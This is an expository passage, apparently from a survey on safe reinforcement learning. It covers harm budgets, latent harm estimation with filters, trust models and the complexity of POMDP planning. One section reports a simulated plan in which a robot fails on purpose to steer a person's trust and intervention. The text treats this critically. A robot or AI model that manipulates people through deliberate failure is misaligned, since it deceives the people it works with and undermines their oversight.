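Increasing the penalty to 500 should make almost no difference to an agent that predicts its costs correctly, but in the experiment the averages rose to 6.50 steps for an allowance of 6 and 5.97 for an allowance of 7. According to the paper, the network probably overestimated slightly how far it would exceed the allowance, and the penalty multiplied this error. A designer who raises the penalty to compensate for an inaccurate network may therefore get an agent that leaves most of its harm budget unused.

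### Raising the budget during training

Changing the budget during training can reduce the harm done while the agent learns. *Effects of Safety State Augmentation on Safe Exploration* (Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues, 2022) calls this method Simmer. It starts the agent with a small budget and raises it in stages to the intended one. Sootla and colleagues got the idea from observing that agents with smaller budgets usually had smaller bursts of harm early in training.

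A fixed schedule doesn't change if the agent starts to break its limit, so Simmer adjusts the budget automatically. One version compares the observed cost with the scheduled budget after each round of training. It lowers the budget if the cost is too high, taking into account past errors as well as the latest one. The other version uses Q-learning to decide whether to raise, keep or lower the budget.

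On the single-pendulum task, both versions had fewer training runs over the limit than the same algorithm with a fixed budget. An initial burst of violations remained, though a smaller starting budget reduced it. Sootla and colleagues see no way to eliminate it without further assumptions about the environment. In several Safety Gym tasks, they raised the budget from 10 to 25 in steps of 5. The agents earned about as much reward as agents trained with a fixed budget and generally caused less harm. This approach needs more training data because the agent in effect learns a series of policies, one for each budget.

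A schedule does less to remedy missing harm levels than random starting budgets do. It gives the agent experience of starting with little budget, but only early in training, and the network may lose some of what it learned then as training continues. The schedule also never goes beyond the intended budget.

The Simmer paper reports another benefit of the added variable. When the limit applied only to the average cost, a standard algorithm with the remaining budget as an input had almost no violations on the single-pendulum task, whereas the same algorithm without it had trouble converging. In theory, an agent doesn't need memory for such a limit. Sootla and colleagues suggest that the variable still makes learning easier because it shows at every step how close the agent is to a violation, which the agent would otherwise learn only at the end of the episode. They used three seeds and the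 same settings for both versions, and they acknowledge that tuning could improve the version without the variable.

### Giving the policy the limit itself

The remaining budget is all an agent needs to know about a strict limit on additive harm, but not about a limit on *expected* harm. An agent with an expected limit of 10 should act differently from one with a limit of 20, even if neither has caused any harm so far. Several methods therefore use the limit as an input, so that one network can handle many limits.

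Constraint-conditioned policy optimization (2023) trains a policy at a few limits that is meant to work at others too. The Constrained Decision Transformer (2023) learns from recorded runs instead of new experience. It predicts the next action from recent events and two targets, the reward still to earn and the harm still allowed. The Constraint-Conditioned Actor-Critic (2025) also learns from records. It models how the typical states and actions change with the limit, and uses this to handle situations missing from the records.

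All three still have to extrapolate when the limit is outside the data. Suppose that total harm in the recorded runs lies between 10 and 40. If a designer enters a limit of 2, the network will produce actions, but the data contain no example of finishing the task with so little harm, and doing so may be impossible.

### Rescaling and clipping the input

A designer can also change the input so that unfamiliar values occur less often. Mhamed and Gu divide the accumulated cost by the budget and cap the result just above 1, reasoning that the agent should behave the same way however far it has exceeded the limit. The network then never receives a larger value, and any run that exceeds the limit in training provides data for all higher levels.

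Capping the harm input just above the threshold assumes that further harm makes no difference, which is often false when people recover. In the scheduling example, where the threshold is 0.8, a worker at 0.81 is back below it after one rest, while a worker at 0.95 needs two. With the cap, the network receives the same input for both workers.

Dividing by the budget can cause problems if the budget changes later. Half of a budget of 10 and half of a budget of 100 both appear as 0.5, but 5 more units of harm would use up everything that remains in the first case and a tenth of it in the second. If a policy was trained with a budget of 60, the designer should therefore keep dividing by 60. A new budget of 40 then starts at 0.67, and one of 80 starts at 1.33, which shows that it is outside the trained range.

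Discounting can push the input out of range even if the agent does nothing harmful. If future costs count for less, the remaining budget must grow by a factor of 1/γ at each step. With γ = 0.99, it reaches 2.7 times its original value after 100 steps without cost. Sootla and colleagues did not discount costs in their experiments. Ávila Pires and colleagues did, and in one of their tests some agents earned nothing. Errors in the network's estimates made every action appear equally good, so the agents moved at random while their negative stock grew in magnitude, until no future reward could make up for it.

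If the designer knows the highest harm level that occurred in training, the agent can replace any level above it with that maximum before passing it to the network. An agent that learned to keep workers below 0.4 would then treat a worker at 0.7 as if they were at 0.4, and let them rest. After six rests, the worker's true level is 0.372, which is within the network's training range. This does not help the agent that learned from the careful manager's records, because its network also predicts no damage from intense work at 0.4.

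## Estimating a harm level that cannot be observed

Most of the methods so far assume that the agent can observe the current harm level, but it can't directly measure a worker's fatigue or a customer's lost trust. It has to calculate the level from its own past actions, infer it from what people say and do, or combine the two. A harm level that the agent can neither observe nor compute exactly is a *latent harm level*. The size and duration of the error in the agent's estimate depend on what it doesn't know.

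### Four situations and their errors

If the agent knows the starting level, the harm update and every dose, it can compute h exactly. The dosage variable in HeartSteps works this way, because the app records its own suggestions.

An agent may know all of this except the starting level. Recovery then multiplies the error in the estimate by λ at every step, as it does with an old rounding error. With λ = 0.9, about a tenth of the error is left after 22 steps, and with λ = 1 it never shrinks. Even with recovery, the error may not shrink soon enough to prevent an injury. If a worker arrives from another job with a harm level of 0.5 and the agent assumes 0, it expects the level to be 0.57 after two steps of intense work. The true level is 0.75 after the first step and 0.975 after the second, which is past the injury threshold of 0.8.

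A wrong recovery factor causes a lasting error. Under a constant dose d, the level approaches d/(1 − λ). For a dose of 0.05, this is 0.5 with λ = 0.9 and 0.625 with λ = 0.92, so an agent that assumes 0.9 when the true value is 0.92 ends up with an estimate that is 0.125 too low. The schedule of three moderate steps and one rest is safe forever with λ = 0.9 but injures a worker with λ = 0.92 at step 22. People also differ in *sensitivity*, a factor κ that scales how much the same work tires them. With κ = 1.2, every dose is 20% larger than the agent assumes, and the long-run level is 0.6 instead of 0.5. If there is no recovery, this error grows with every dose.

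Harm may also have causes the agent does not see, such as a second job or a sick child at home. If these add 0.02 per step and λ = 0.9, the estimate ends up 0.02/(1 − 0.9) = 0.2 too low. If the agent knows the average of the outside harm but not its random variation, the estimate is right on average, and its error has a standard deviation of at most σ/√(1 − λ²), where σ is the standard deviation of the outside harm in one step. For σ = 0.05 and λ = 0.9, this limit is 0.115. Without recovery, the standard deviation of the error after t steps is σ√t, which reaches 0.35 after 50 steps.

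### Beliefs and Bayes' rule

Since the agent is uncertain, it can keep a *belief*, a probability distribution over the latent harm level given everything observed so far. It updates the belief in two parts. It first moves every possible level through the harm update. It then multiplies the probability of each resulting level h′ by the probability of the new observation o at that level, and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. As a formula, this is

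new b(h′) ∝ P(o | h′) · Σ P(h′ | h, s, a) · b(h),

where the sum runs over the possible old levels h.

Suppose a worker either arrives rested, with a harm level of 0, or comes from a night shift, with a level of 0.6. The agent gives these cases probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. After one step of moderate work, the level is 0.1 in the first case and 0.64 in the second. The worker then reports being tired. Workers at 0.1 report this with probability 0.2, and workers at 0.64 with probability 0.7. The products are 0.8 · 0.2 = 0.16 and 0.2 · 0.7 = 0.14, so the probability of the higher level rises from 20% to 0.14/0.30, or about 47%.

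The agent needs the whole belief, not just its average. The average here is 0.35, and intense work would be safe at that level. But the worker is certainly not at 0.35, and intense work would have a 47% chance of causing an injury. Planning with the whole belief is much harder than planning when h is known.

If the worker rests and reports being tired again, the same calculation raises the probability of the higher level to about 75%, assuming the report probabilities are unchanged and the errors in the two reports are independent. Often the errors aren't independent. Someone who habitually plays down fatigue errs in the same direction every time, so ten reports from that person may give little more information than one.

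### Three ways to store a belief

A *filter* is an algorithm that repeats this update at every step. The most direct kind, a histogram filter, stores one probability for each value on a grid. It can handle ceilings, thresholds and beliefs with two peaks. For one latent level with 300 possible values, considering every pair of old and new values takes 90,000 multiplications per step. For two such levels, it takes 8.1 billion.

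A *Kalman filter* stores only a mean m and a variance P. For a recovering harm level, it predicts

m⁻ = λm + dose, P⁻ = λ²P + Q,

where Q is the variance of the unseen outside harm in one step. A report o with error variance R then moves the estimate part of the way towards the report:

m = m⁻ + K(o − m⁻), P = (1 − K)P⁻, with K = P⁻/(P⁻ + R).

Suppose the agent estimates the harm level at 0.4, with a standard deviation of 0.2, and assigns moderate work. It predicts a new level of 0.46, but the worker then reports 0.7. If the standard deviation is 0.2 for reports and 0.05 for outside harm, the Kalman gain K is about 0.47, so the agent's new estimate is 0.57, with a standard deviation of 0.14.

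With a report at every step, the standard deviation settles at about 0.08, compared with 0.115 without reports. If harm never fades, the standard deviation settles at about 0.09 with reports, but grows indefinitely without them. Reports therefore help most when harm never fades, because no recovery erases old errors.

The Kalman filter needs very little computation. Ten latent levels require 10 means and 55 variances and covariances, whereas a histogram would need 300¹⁰ probabilities. But the filter assumes a linear harm update and normally distributed errors with known variances. A ceiling on the harm level makes the update nonlinear, and a yes-or-no report doesn't have normally distributed errors. A single mean and variance also can't represent the two separate possibilities in the night-shift example.

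A *particle filter* keeps a set of guesses at the harm level. It applies the harm update to each guess, with some random outside harm, and weights the guess by how well it explains the observation. It then copies guesses with high weights and drops those with low ones. This method works with any harm update, and each guess can include the person's sensitivity as well as the level. *Active Perception of Upper-Limb Functional Mobility through Human-Robot Handovers* (2026) uses a particle filter to estimate a fixed property of a person, arm mobility, partly because the relationship between mobility and the person's joint positions is not linear.

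A thousand guesses require a thousand harm updates per step, and the random error falls only with the square root of the number of guesses. After a surprising observation, most weights may be close to zero, which leaves few useful guesses. Fixed properties such as the sensitivity are also hard to estimate, because copying guesses never produces new values for them. The designer usually has to add small random changes to keep the guesses different from one another.

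### Telling a tired worker from a sensitive one

A filter can estimate several unknowns at once, but a short record may not be enough to separate them. For example, suppose two workers do light work with a dose of 0.05 at every step. Worker A starts at 0.3 and has normal sensitivity, while worker B starts at 0.2 but tires 1.4 times as fast.

| Step | Level of worker A | Level of worker B |
|---|---|---|
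| 1 | 0.32 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.35 | 0.34 |
| 5 | 0.38 | 0.40 |
| 10 | 0.43 | 0.53 |
| 30 | 0.49 | 0.68 |

Suppose the agent knows it is dealing with either A or B and receives one report per step, with independent errors that have a standard deviation of 0.2. Its best guess is right only 59% of the time after five reports, but 97% of the time after 30.

Varying the work helps with estimation. Sensitivity has no effect during rest, so reports from a resting worker give information only about the starting level. Under a constant schedule, workers with different parameters can look the same even over a long record. A worker with κ = 0.8 and λ = 0.92 settles at 0.5, as does one with κ = 1 and λ = 0.9. Once settled, their levels separate only when the schedule changes, and after ten steps of rest they are still just 0.04 apart.

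Some unknowns can't be separated under any schedule. If a worker's reports are proportional to the true level by an unknown factor, then halving that factor and doubling both the starting level and the sensitivity leaves every report unchanged. Only an event tied to the true level, such as an injury at 0.8, can determine the scale.

A trust model by Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human–Robot Teaming*, has a similar ambiguity. It predicts a person's trust in a robot as

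α/(α + β),

where α grows by a fixed amount after each success of the robot and β by another fixed amount after each failure. The starting values of α and β and the two increments differ between people. Multiplying all four by ten leaves every prediction unchanged, so only the scatter of a person's ratings around the prediction can settle their overall size. Guo and Yang deal with short records by starting from the values they found for other people and adjusting them as ratings arrive. For most participants, the increment for failures was the larger one.

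### How accurately trust can be estimated

The size of estimation errors is best documented for trust, although the errors are always measured against the person's own rating. Xu (2016), in *Efficient Collaboration with Trust-Seeking Robots*, describes OPTIMo, a model developed with Gregory Dudek that estimates how much a supervisor trusts a robot. It represents the estimate as a histogram over trust levels from 0 to 1, and starts with equal probability for every level because participants found it hard to rate a robot they had never worked with.

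In the experiment, 21 robotics researchers supervised a simulated drone that followed coastlines, roads and similar boundaries. They could take over the steering at any time. OPTIMo predicts the next trust level from how often the drone's tracking fails, and then corrects the belief using three kinds of evidence:

- whether the supervisor took over
- button presses for trust gained, lost or unchanged
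- a trust rating after each one-minute session.

A separate variable records when the supervisor had to switch to a new boundary. Without it, the model would count a takeover required by the task as a sign of distrust. The model also allows for wrong button presses, which participants said they often made.

For one participant, trust rose by 0.0064 during three seconds of good performance and fell by 0.0118 at a first failure. Tracking such small changes requires a fine grid, because on a coarse one trust would get stuck at one level, just as a slowly rising harm level would. Xu calculates that representing this person's gains requires at least 156 levels. Results were poor and unstable with up to 150 levels and did not improve beyond about 300.

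Xu fitted the model to each person's first five sessions and tested it on the next five. Guo and Yang used existing data from 39 people who searched for threats with the help of four simulated drones and rated their trust after each of 100 trials. Their model received the first ten ratings and then only an occasional one. The table gives the root mean square error, an average that weights large errors more heavily.

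| Model | Ratings available during the test | Error on a scale from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| OPTIMo, updated every 3 seconds | none | 0.16 |
| OPTIMo, updated every 150 seconds | none | 0.12 |
| Guo and Yang | every 25th trial | 0.085 |
| Guo and Yang | every 10th trial | 0.072 |
| Guo and Yang | every 2nd trial | 0.059 |

An error of 0.12 is slightly more than one dose of moderate work in the scheduling example. The two sets of results are not directly comparable, because the tasks differ and Guo and Yang's model receives new ratings during the task. When Guo and Yang tested OPTIMo on their own data, it had an error of 0.139, but they had removed the takeovers from its inputs so that all models used the same information.

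Asking participants for ratings more often improved Guo and Yang's model more than lengthening the initial run of ratings did. Increasing that run from 10 to 40 ratings reduced the error only from 0.072 to 0.068. The model also fit some participants poorly, which the average errors don't show. Some participants' trust swung widely throughout, and four reported almost no trust whatever the drones did. In Xu's study, predictions correlated significantly with the ratings for only a third of the participants, but with five test ratings each, even a good model's predictions would often fall short of significance.

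Both experiments were short. *A Predictive Model of Human Trust Evolution Over Time in AI-based Recommendations* covers 53 people who did a visual search task over several weeks. On new data, its best model explained 64.9% of the variation in reported trust, so the typical error was still about 59% of the standard deviation of the ratings.

### Fatigue, burden and written descriptions

Researchers usually measure fatigue and mental workload with questionnaires, but filling them in interrupts the work. Sensors avoid this. Guo and Yang list studies that inferred trust from brain activity, skin response or eye movements, but caution that such devices can be intrusive or sensitive to noise. The burden an app causes is even harder to measure. HeartSteps can count its own suggestions, but the count leaves out burden a person may feel from illness, stress or other apps.

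People can describe such causes in their own words. *Enhancing Adaptive Behavioral Interventions with LLM Inference from Participant-Described States*, a 2025 paper by Karine and Marlin, uses a language model to interpret these descriptions. In the paper's simulated walking programme, a learning algorithm proposes a message each day. The language model reads the person's latest description, such as a complaint about a twisted ankle, and blocks the message if the person seems unable to walk.

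The largest of three language models judged 99.9% of the descriptions correctly, and the two smaller ones 91.8% and 88.1%. The smaller models mostly erred by blocking messages to people who could walk. The combined system earned clearly more reward than the learning algorithm alone when simulated people had a 30% chance per day of becoming unable to walk, but there was little difference when the chance was 5%.

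The most accurate model did not earn the most reward. Karine and Marlin suggest that this was because the learning algorithm considers only the immediate benefit and sends too many messages. A wrong inference that blocks a message could make up for this fault by giving the person time to recover from habituation.

Accuracy would probably be lower for a harm level. ChatGPT wrote the descriptions from instructions that stated whether the person could walk, and the language model had to recover only that yes-or-no fact. A real person who writes "I'm tired" could be at many different fatigue levels. An agent could still use the language model's answer as the observation in Bayes' rule, with error rates measured on real descriptions. It would also have to allow for days without an answer.

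### Learning the harm signal from labelled histories

Filters need a rule for updating the harm level, even if some of the numbers in it are unknown. Sometimes a designer can recognise a harmful history but can't write down such a rule. Low and Kumar (2024), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Learned Non-Markovian Safety Constraints*, train a network on histories labelled only "safe" or "unsafe". The network is *recurrent*, meaning it keeps a list of numbers as its memory and updates the list at every step from the current state and action. This memory replaces h, and the policy receives it as an extra input.

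At each step, the network also outputs a probability that the step is safe, given the memory. The product of these probabilities is the predicted probability that the whole history is safe. Fifty steps at 0.999 give 0.95, while a single step at 0.01 brings the product to 0.01 or less. This fits how the histories are labeled, since a history is unsafe if any part of it is. The product also makes it possible to turn one label for a whole history into a penalty for each step. The penalty is the negative logarithm of that step's probability, and an ordinary learning algorithm can use it.

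Low and Kumar tested the method on simulated robots with rules that the network had to learn. In one task, the average speed over the last 50 steps had to stay below a limit. In another, the robot could spend at most 15% of the last 20 steps outside a safe zone. A single running level cannot represent such rules exactly, because it does not track when each old value drops out of the window. The trained networks classified about 97–99% of histories correctly.

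Each task used about 400,000 histories. An agent learning without any safety limit generated them, and a script that knew the true rule labelled them. An equivalent workplace dataset would cover 400 daily shifts for each of 1,000 workers and include enough injuries for the network to learn from. Overall accuracy can mislead when harm is rare. If 1% of histories are unsafe, a network that labels every history safe is 99% accurate.

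The learned memory has no units, so a designer cannot set it to "0.7" to start training with an exhausted worker, or check it against a known threshold. It is also a single estimate, without a probability distribution over possible harm levels. The agent can compute it exactly from the recorded history, but two workers with the same history get the same memory even if they differ in sensitivity or in what happened at home.

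## Choosing actions when the harm level is hidden

Once a filter has given the agent a belief about the harm level, the agent can act on its best estimate, plan with the whole belief, or assume a level near the top of the plausible range. Planning with the whole belief leads to the best decisions in principle, but it is by far the hardest to compute.

### Planning over beliefs

A *partially observable Markov decision process* (POMDP) is an MDP in which the agent receives observations that depend on the state, but does not see the whole state. Here it sees the base state s and perhaps a report o from the worker, but not h. The belief b contains everything from the past that matters for future decisions, so it can take the place of h in the Bellman equation:

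V(s, b) = max over a of [ Σ b(h) · r(s, h, a) + γ · Σ P(s′, o | s, b, a) · V(s′, b′) ]

The first sum runs over the possible harm levels, and the second runs over the next base states and reports. Bayes' rule gives the new belief b′ for each pair of next base state and report.

Planning is difficult because there are so many possible beliefs. A belief over 100 harm levels consists of 100 probabilities that add up to 1, so the space of beliefs has 99 dimensions. Even if the planner rounds every probability to a multiple of 0.1, there are about 43 trillion beliefs for each base state, compared with 100 harm levels when h is known. Planning over histories instead of beliefs helps only over a few steps. With three actions and a yes-or-no report after each one, there are about 60 million possible histories after ten steps.

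The agent's belief about a hidden harm level is sometimes much simpler. Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi (2022), in *Planning in Observable POMDPs in Quasipolynomial Time*, point out that an agent with a known model always knows the hidden state if transitions are deterministic, even without observations. The agent must also know the starting state. If a worker either arrives rested or comes from a night shift, and no unseen harm occurs later, the agent needs three numbers: the harm level in each case and the probability that the worker came from a night shift. The belief spreads over many levels only when harm keeps occurring from causes the agent can't see.

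### What a mean and a variance leave out

The agent can also compress the belief to a mean and a variance, which reduces it from 99 dimensions to two. This works well if the losses change smoothly with h. Near a threshold, the decision depends on the tail of the belief, which the mean and variance may describe badly.

In the scheduling example, intense work causes an injury if h is above about 0.556. For two beliefs, the table compares the true risk with the risk the agent would calculate from a normal distribution with the same mean and variance.

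| Belief | Mean | Standard deviation | True risk | Risk from the normal distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 88% at 0.1, 12% at 0.6 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 12% | 0.7% |
| 95% at 0.5, 5% at 0.7 | 0.51 | 0.04 | 5% | 15% |

Suppose intense work earns 1 more unit of reward than moderate work and an injury reduces the reward by 10, so the agent should accept an injury risk of up to 10%. With the compressed belief, the agent assigns intense work to the first worker, whose risk is above 10%, but not to the second, whose risk is below it.

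Storing only the tail probability doesn't solve the problem, because the agent can't update it. To find the probability that h is above 0.556 after a rest, the agent needs the probability that h was above 0.617 before the rest, which the stored number doesn't provide. The agent can instead keep a full filter while acting and compress the belief only to look up an action, but the policy still comes from a simplified plan, as it does with a rounded harm level.

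### How hard the general problem is

Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis proved in *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* (1987) that finding the best policy is PSPACE-complete when the agent only partially observes the state. This problem is therefore probably harder than the knapsack problem. If the agent observes the full state, finding the best policy takes polynomial time.

Settling for less than the optimum does not make the problem easy in the worst case. Coming within a fixed distance of the optimal value is still PSPACE-hard, according to Golowich and colleagues. A policy that uses only the latest observation is easy to store, but it can be arbitrarily bad, and finding the best such policy is NP-hard. *The Complexity of Optimal Small Policies* shows that choosing the best policy with a short description is hard for a class of problems that contains all of NP.

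Learning can be just as difficult. *When Is Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning Not Scary?* (Liu, Chung and colleagues, 2022) describes a problem resembling a combination lock. The hidden state starts as good and stays good only if the agent takes the one correct action at each step. The agent finds out whether it succeeded only at the end, so it has to try whole sequences. With three actions and 50 steps, there are about 2.4 · 10²³ sequences.

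A fatigue level that rises with work and falls with rest is much more regular than a combination lock. Researchers have therefore looked for conditions that rule out the worst cases, and most of these conditions concern how much an agent can learn about the hidden state from its observations.

### Whether reports are informative enough

The condition that Golowich and colleagues use is called *γ-observability*. (This γ is not the discount factor.) For any two beliefs b and b′, the resulting distributions of observations must satisfy

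distance between observation distributions ≥ γ · distance between b and b′,

where the distance is the sum of the absolute differences in probability. For example, a sensor that shows the true state half the time and a random state otherwise has γ = 1/2.

Under this condition, the agent gradually forgets a wrong starting belief, whatever the transitions are. After t steps, the expected distance between the correct belief and one that started with equal probabilities for all S states is at most (1 − γ⁴)^t · S. The agent can therefore base its actions on a limited number of recent observations. Planning takes *quasipolynomial* time, which grows faster than any polynomial but more slowly than an exponential. Under a standard assumption in complexity theory, no polynomial-time method exists even for constant γ.

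Fatigue reports meet this condition poorly. The condition can hold only if there are at least as many possible observations as hidden states, so a yes-or-no report can't distinguish all beliefs over 100 harm levels. If workers at harm level h report being tired with probability h, a worker known to be at 0.5 is as likely to report being tired as one equally likely to be at 0.2 or 0.8.

Numerical ratings are better, but a fine grid makes the condition almost meaningless. If ratings have a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.2, workers with harm levels of 0.50 and 0.51 get nearly the same ratings, and γ is at most about 0.02. With levels 0.1 apart, γ can be as high as about 0.2. The ratings are equally good in both cases, and confusing 0.50 with 0.51 would rarely lead to a bad decision, but the theorem requires the agent to tell all levels apart. The guarantee is weak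 even with a good sensor. With γ = 1/2 and 100 levels, the bound on the distance between beliefs takes 108 steps to fall below 0.1.

Dobson, Jog and Shiu (2026) give a less demanding condition in *Quasipolynomial-Time Planning for Decodable POMDPs*. A POMDP is *ρ-decodable* if some rule for guessing the state from a single observation is right with probability at least ρ, whatever the true state is. If ρ is 1/2, the chance of seven wrong guesses in a row is below 1%. The agent doesn't know which guess was right, but it can keep a probability distribution over when the last correct guess occurred and calculate forward from there. This lets it plan in quasipolynomial time even if it doesn't forget its starting belief. A designer can also compute the best ρ efficiently, whereas computing the best γ is NP-hard in general.

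This condition allows fewer observations than states, but ρ cannot exceed the number of observations divided by the number of states. With yes-or-no reports and 100 harm levels, ρ is at most 0.02. The agent may need 228 guesses to be 99% sure that one was right. The time bound also has 1/ρ in its exponent, so the bound grows quickly as ρ shrinks. With ten levels, ρ could be as high as 0.2, so a coarse harm scale helps much more when the level is hidden than when it is known.

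### Learning from reports and from recent history

Liu and colleagues show that an agent can learn a good policy from a polynomial number of episodes if the problem is *weakly revealing*, a condition close to γ-observability. Their algorithm keeps every model that fits the data well and follows the best policy for the most favourable of these models. This reduces the data needed, but the planning step is still intractable in general.

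If there are fewer possible reports than harm levels, the algorithm can use several reports in a row. With yes-or-no reports and 100 harm levels, it needs at least four. To collect informative sequences, the agent follows its policy for part of an episode and then takes random actions. If the harm is fatigue, the agent would be assigning random tasks to someone who may be exhausted. The number of episodes can also grow exponentially with the number of reports needed, and Liu and colleagues prove that this growth is unavoidable for some problems.

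When a single observation doesn't reveal enough about the hidden state, a short memory can. In *Provable Reinforcement Learning with a Short-Term Memory*, Efroni, Jin and colleagues (2022) study problems in which the last m observations and actions determine the hidden state exactly. For example, one camera image doesn't show how fast a robot is moving, but a few recent images do. An agent that treats every recent history as a separate state needs a number of samples proportional to (OA)^m, where O is the number of observations and A is the number of actions. No algorithm can avoid a factor of A^m in the worst case.

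When fatigue recovers with a factor of 0.9, less than 5% of any harm is left after 29 steps, so the last 29 actions nearly determine the fatigue level if no unseen harm occurs. There are about 69 trillion sequences of 29 actions, but an agent that knows how harm updates can reduce each sequence to one number. If harm doesn't recover, no short history is enough, because an unknown dose from the first day counts as much as one from today.

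Lost trust can be harder in this respect because people often regain it slowly, so old events still matter, and because many interactions show only whether a person accepted or rejected help. So none of these theorems guarantees fast planning when trust is divided into many levels. Designers can instead use a few trust levels and an approximate planner.

### A robot that plans with a person's trust

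*Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2018) does this for a robot that clears three water bottles, a can of fish and a wine glass from a table. As the robot reaches for an object, the person either lets it continue or steps in and moves the object. The team earns nothing if the person steps in, and earns the following rewards if the robot acts:

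| Object | Robot succeeds | Robot fails |
|---|---|---|
| Bottle | 1 | 0 |
| Can | 2 | −4 |
| Glass | 3 | −9 |

Trust θ lies on a scale from 1 to 7. After each outcome, the new level is normally distributed around αθ + β, where α and β depend on the object and on whether the robot succeeded, failed or was interrupted. Trust also determines the probability q that the person assigns to the robot's success. The person lets the robot continue with probability

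1/(1 + e^(−x)), where x = q · (reward for success) + (1 − q) · (reward for failure).

Someone who thinks the robot has a 90% chance of moving the glass safely lets it try 86% of the time. If they think the chance is 70%, they let it try 35% of the time.

The team estimated the model using data from 222 online participants, who rated their trust after each object. Trust rose after successes and fell after failures, and it fell further when it had been high. Including trust improved the model's prediction of people's choices only slightly, raising the log-likelihood from −156.4 to −153.4. The model with trust also has more parameters, so this is weak evidence that the trust level matters for behaviour.

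The robot then planned with SARSOP, an algorithm that saves time by concentrating on beliefs that can occur under near-optimal policies. The robot did not see trust ratings. It moved the bottles first, which people rarely stepped in to stop, and reached for the glass once trust had probably risen. A comparison robot ignored trust and started with the glass.

The robot always succeeded in both experiments. Among 201 online participants, people stepped in 54% less often for the can and 31% less often for the glass when the robot accounted for their trust in its planning. With a real robot and 20 participants, the reductions were 100% for the can and 71% for the glass. Teams also earned significantly more in both experiments when the robot planned this way.

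These results show that the order of the objects matters, but not how much the robot gained from tracking a belief. A fixed rule to start with the bottles might have earned nearly as much, but the experiments did not test one. Average trust also did not differ significantly between the two robots.

Chen and colleagues then considered a robot that drops the glass 90% of the time. Letting it try reduces the team's reward by 7.8 on average, so trusting it too much is a problem. They reduced the reward for bottles to 0.3 and allowed the robot to fail on purpose. The best plan was to reach for the can first to test the person's trust. If the person doesn't step in, the robot deliberately fails with the bottles so that the person will step in at the glass.

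In 10,000 simulated runs, this plan earned an average of −1.36, compared with −1.65 for a plan that maximized trust, so maximizing trust is not always best, at least in the learned model. No people took part in this test. They might respond differently if they realized that the failures were deliberate, and a robot that could speak could warn them instead. This example is a reason for an agent that treats lost trust as harm to penalize only the loss of *justified* trust.

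Later studies extend the same approach. *Getting to Know One Another* (2020) describes a planner that tracks what a person and a robot believe about each other's intentions and abilities, and reports that the planner raised team performance and trust. *Trust-Aware Motion Planning for Human-Robot Collaboration under Distribution Temporal Logic Specifications* (2023) adds formal task requirements to a trust POMDP in which a supervisor can take over from the robot.

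### Simulated messages with hidden habituation

*Assessing the Impact of Context Inference Error and Partial Observability* (Karine, Klasnja and colleagues, 2023) tests the effect of hiding the harm level more directly. The agent sends messages that encourage a simulated person to walk. At each decision, the person is either stressed or not, with equal probability, and the agent can tailor a message to either condition. The person also has a habituation level h and a disengagement risk d, which change as follows.

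| Action | New habituation h′ | New risk d′ | Extra walking steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| No message | 0.9h | d | 0 |
| General message | min(1, h + 0.05) | 0.9d | 50(1 − h′) |
| Message tailored to the true condition | min(1, h + 0.05) | 0.9d | 200(1 − h′) |
| Message tailored to the wrong condition | min(1, h + 0.05) | min(1, d + 0.4) | 0 |

An episode lasts at most 50 decisions and ends early if d reaches 1. Starting from zero risk, three wrong messages in a row are enough to end it. Silence reduces habituation but not the risk, which falls only when the person receives a suitable message.

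Karine and colleagues compared two learning algorithms, running each with three random seeds. The first was a deep version of Q-learning, which is a value-based method. The second was REINFORCE, a *policy-gradient* method, which directly adjusts the probability of each action. When the agents could not observe h and d, they received a clock that alternated between 0 and 1.

With perfect information about stress, hiding h and d reduced the value-based agent's total reward from about 3,000 to about 1,500. The policy-gradient agent lost only a little, but it trained on 15,000 episodes, compared with 1,000 for the value-based agent. At one decision a day, 15,000 full episodes would take a single person about 2,000 years. The extra data probably don't explain the whole difference, because the value-based agent's learning curve had levelled off at the lower reward. Unlike deep Q-learning, REINFORCE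 also has a convergence guarantee that still holds when the agent observes only part of the state.

The alternating clock may explain why hiding the levels reduced the policy-gradient agent's performance so little. For a person who starts with h = 0.1, sending a correctly tailored message at every decision earns 1,530 in total, while sending one at every second decision earns 3,150. The two agents earned close to these totals, which suggests that the value-based agent sent too often and the policy-gradient agent learned to send about half the time. In the long run, sending a message at every second decision earns 50 extra walking steps per decision, and sending at two of every five earns about 53, so in this simulation a simple schedule comes close to the best an agent can do.

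The experiment also measures the effect of having no memory more than the effect of uncertainty. Both levels follow fixed formulas, so an agent that knew the starting levels and remembered its own messages could calculate h exactly, and with perfect information about stress it could calculate d too. Even with uncertain information, the agent could tell whether a tailored message fitted, because a wrong message produces no extra walking. Karine and colleagues suggest adding memory, a recurrent network or a belief about the hidden levels, but did not test any of these.

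A *recurrent policy*, which has a learned memory like Low and Kumar's network, could learn the habituation formula from experience. But if the designer knows the formula, as with the dosage variable in HeartSteps, the designer can give the agent the calculated level so that it doesn't have to learn the formula from data.

*StepCountJITAI* (Karine and Marlin, 2024) is a version of the simulator that would make a better test. The rates at which habituation and risk rise and fall differ between simulated people, by up to 25% in the main experiment, and the levels also change randomly, so an agent can no longer calculate h and d exactly from its own messages. However, the agents in all the paper's learning experiments observed both levels directly. Their score of about 3,000 is a useful benchmark for recurrent policies and belief-based agents run with the same settings, but it is not evidence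 of how well such agents would perform.

### Best estimate, whole belief or cautious estimate

The first simulation also compares acting on a best estimate with acting on probabilities. When the agents could not observe stress directly, they received either the more likely condition or the probability of each condition. The table shows how much more total reward they earned with the probabilities when h and d were visible.

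| Wrong guesses about stress | Gain for the value-based agent | Gain for the policy-gradient agent |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 483 | 282 |
| 17% | 763 | 515 |
| 27% | 518 | 220 |
| 31% | 320 | 99 |
| 41% | 51 | −26 |

The gains in the last row are not statistically significant. When given probabilities, the policy-gradient agent often sent nothing if it was unsure. When given the best guess, it sent more tailored messages and lost more people. Probabilities helped less when almost every case was uncertain, because they rarely showed when a tailored message was safe. Stress in this simulation is independent from one decision to the next, so the result may not fully apply to a harm level that builds up.

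In the scheduling example, suppose the agent's belief about the harm level is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.08, which is about what a Kalman filter gives with a report at every step. Intense work again earns 1 more than moderate work, and an injury subtracts 10. The cautious agent acts as if the harm level were 0.13 above its best estimate, because the true level has only a 5% chance of being higher than that.

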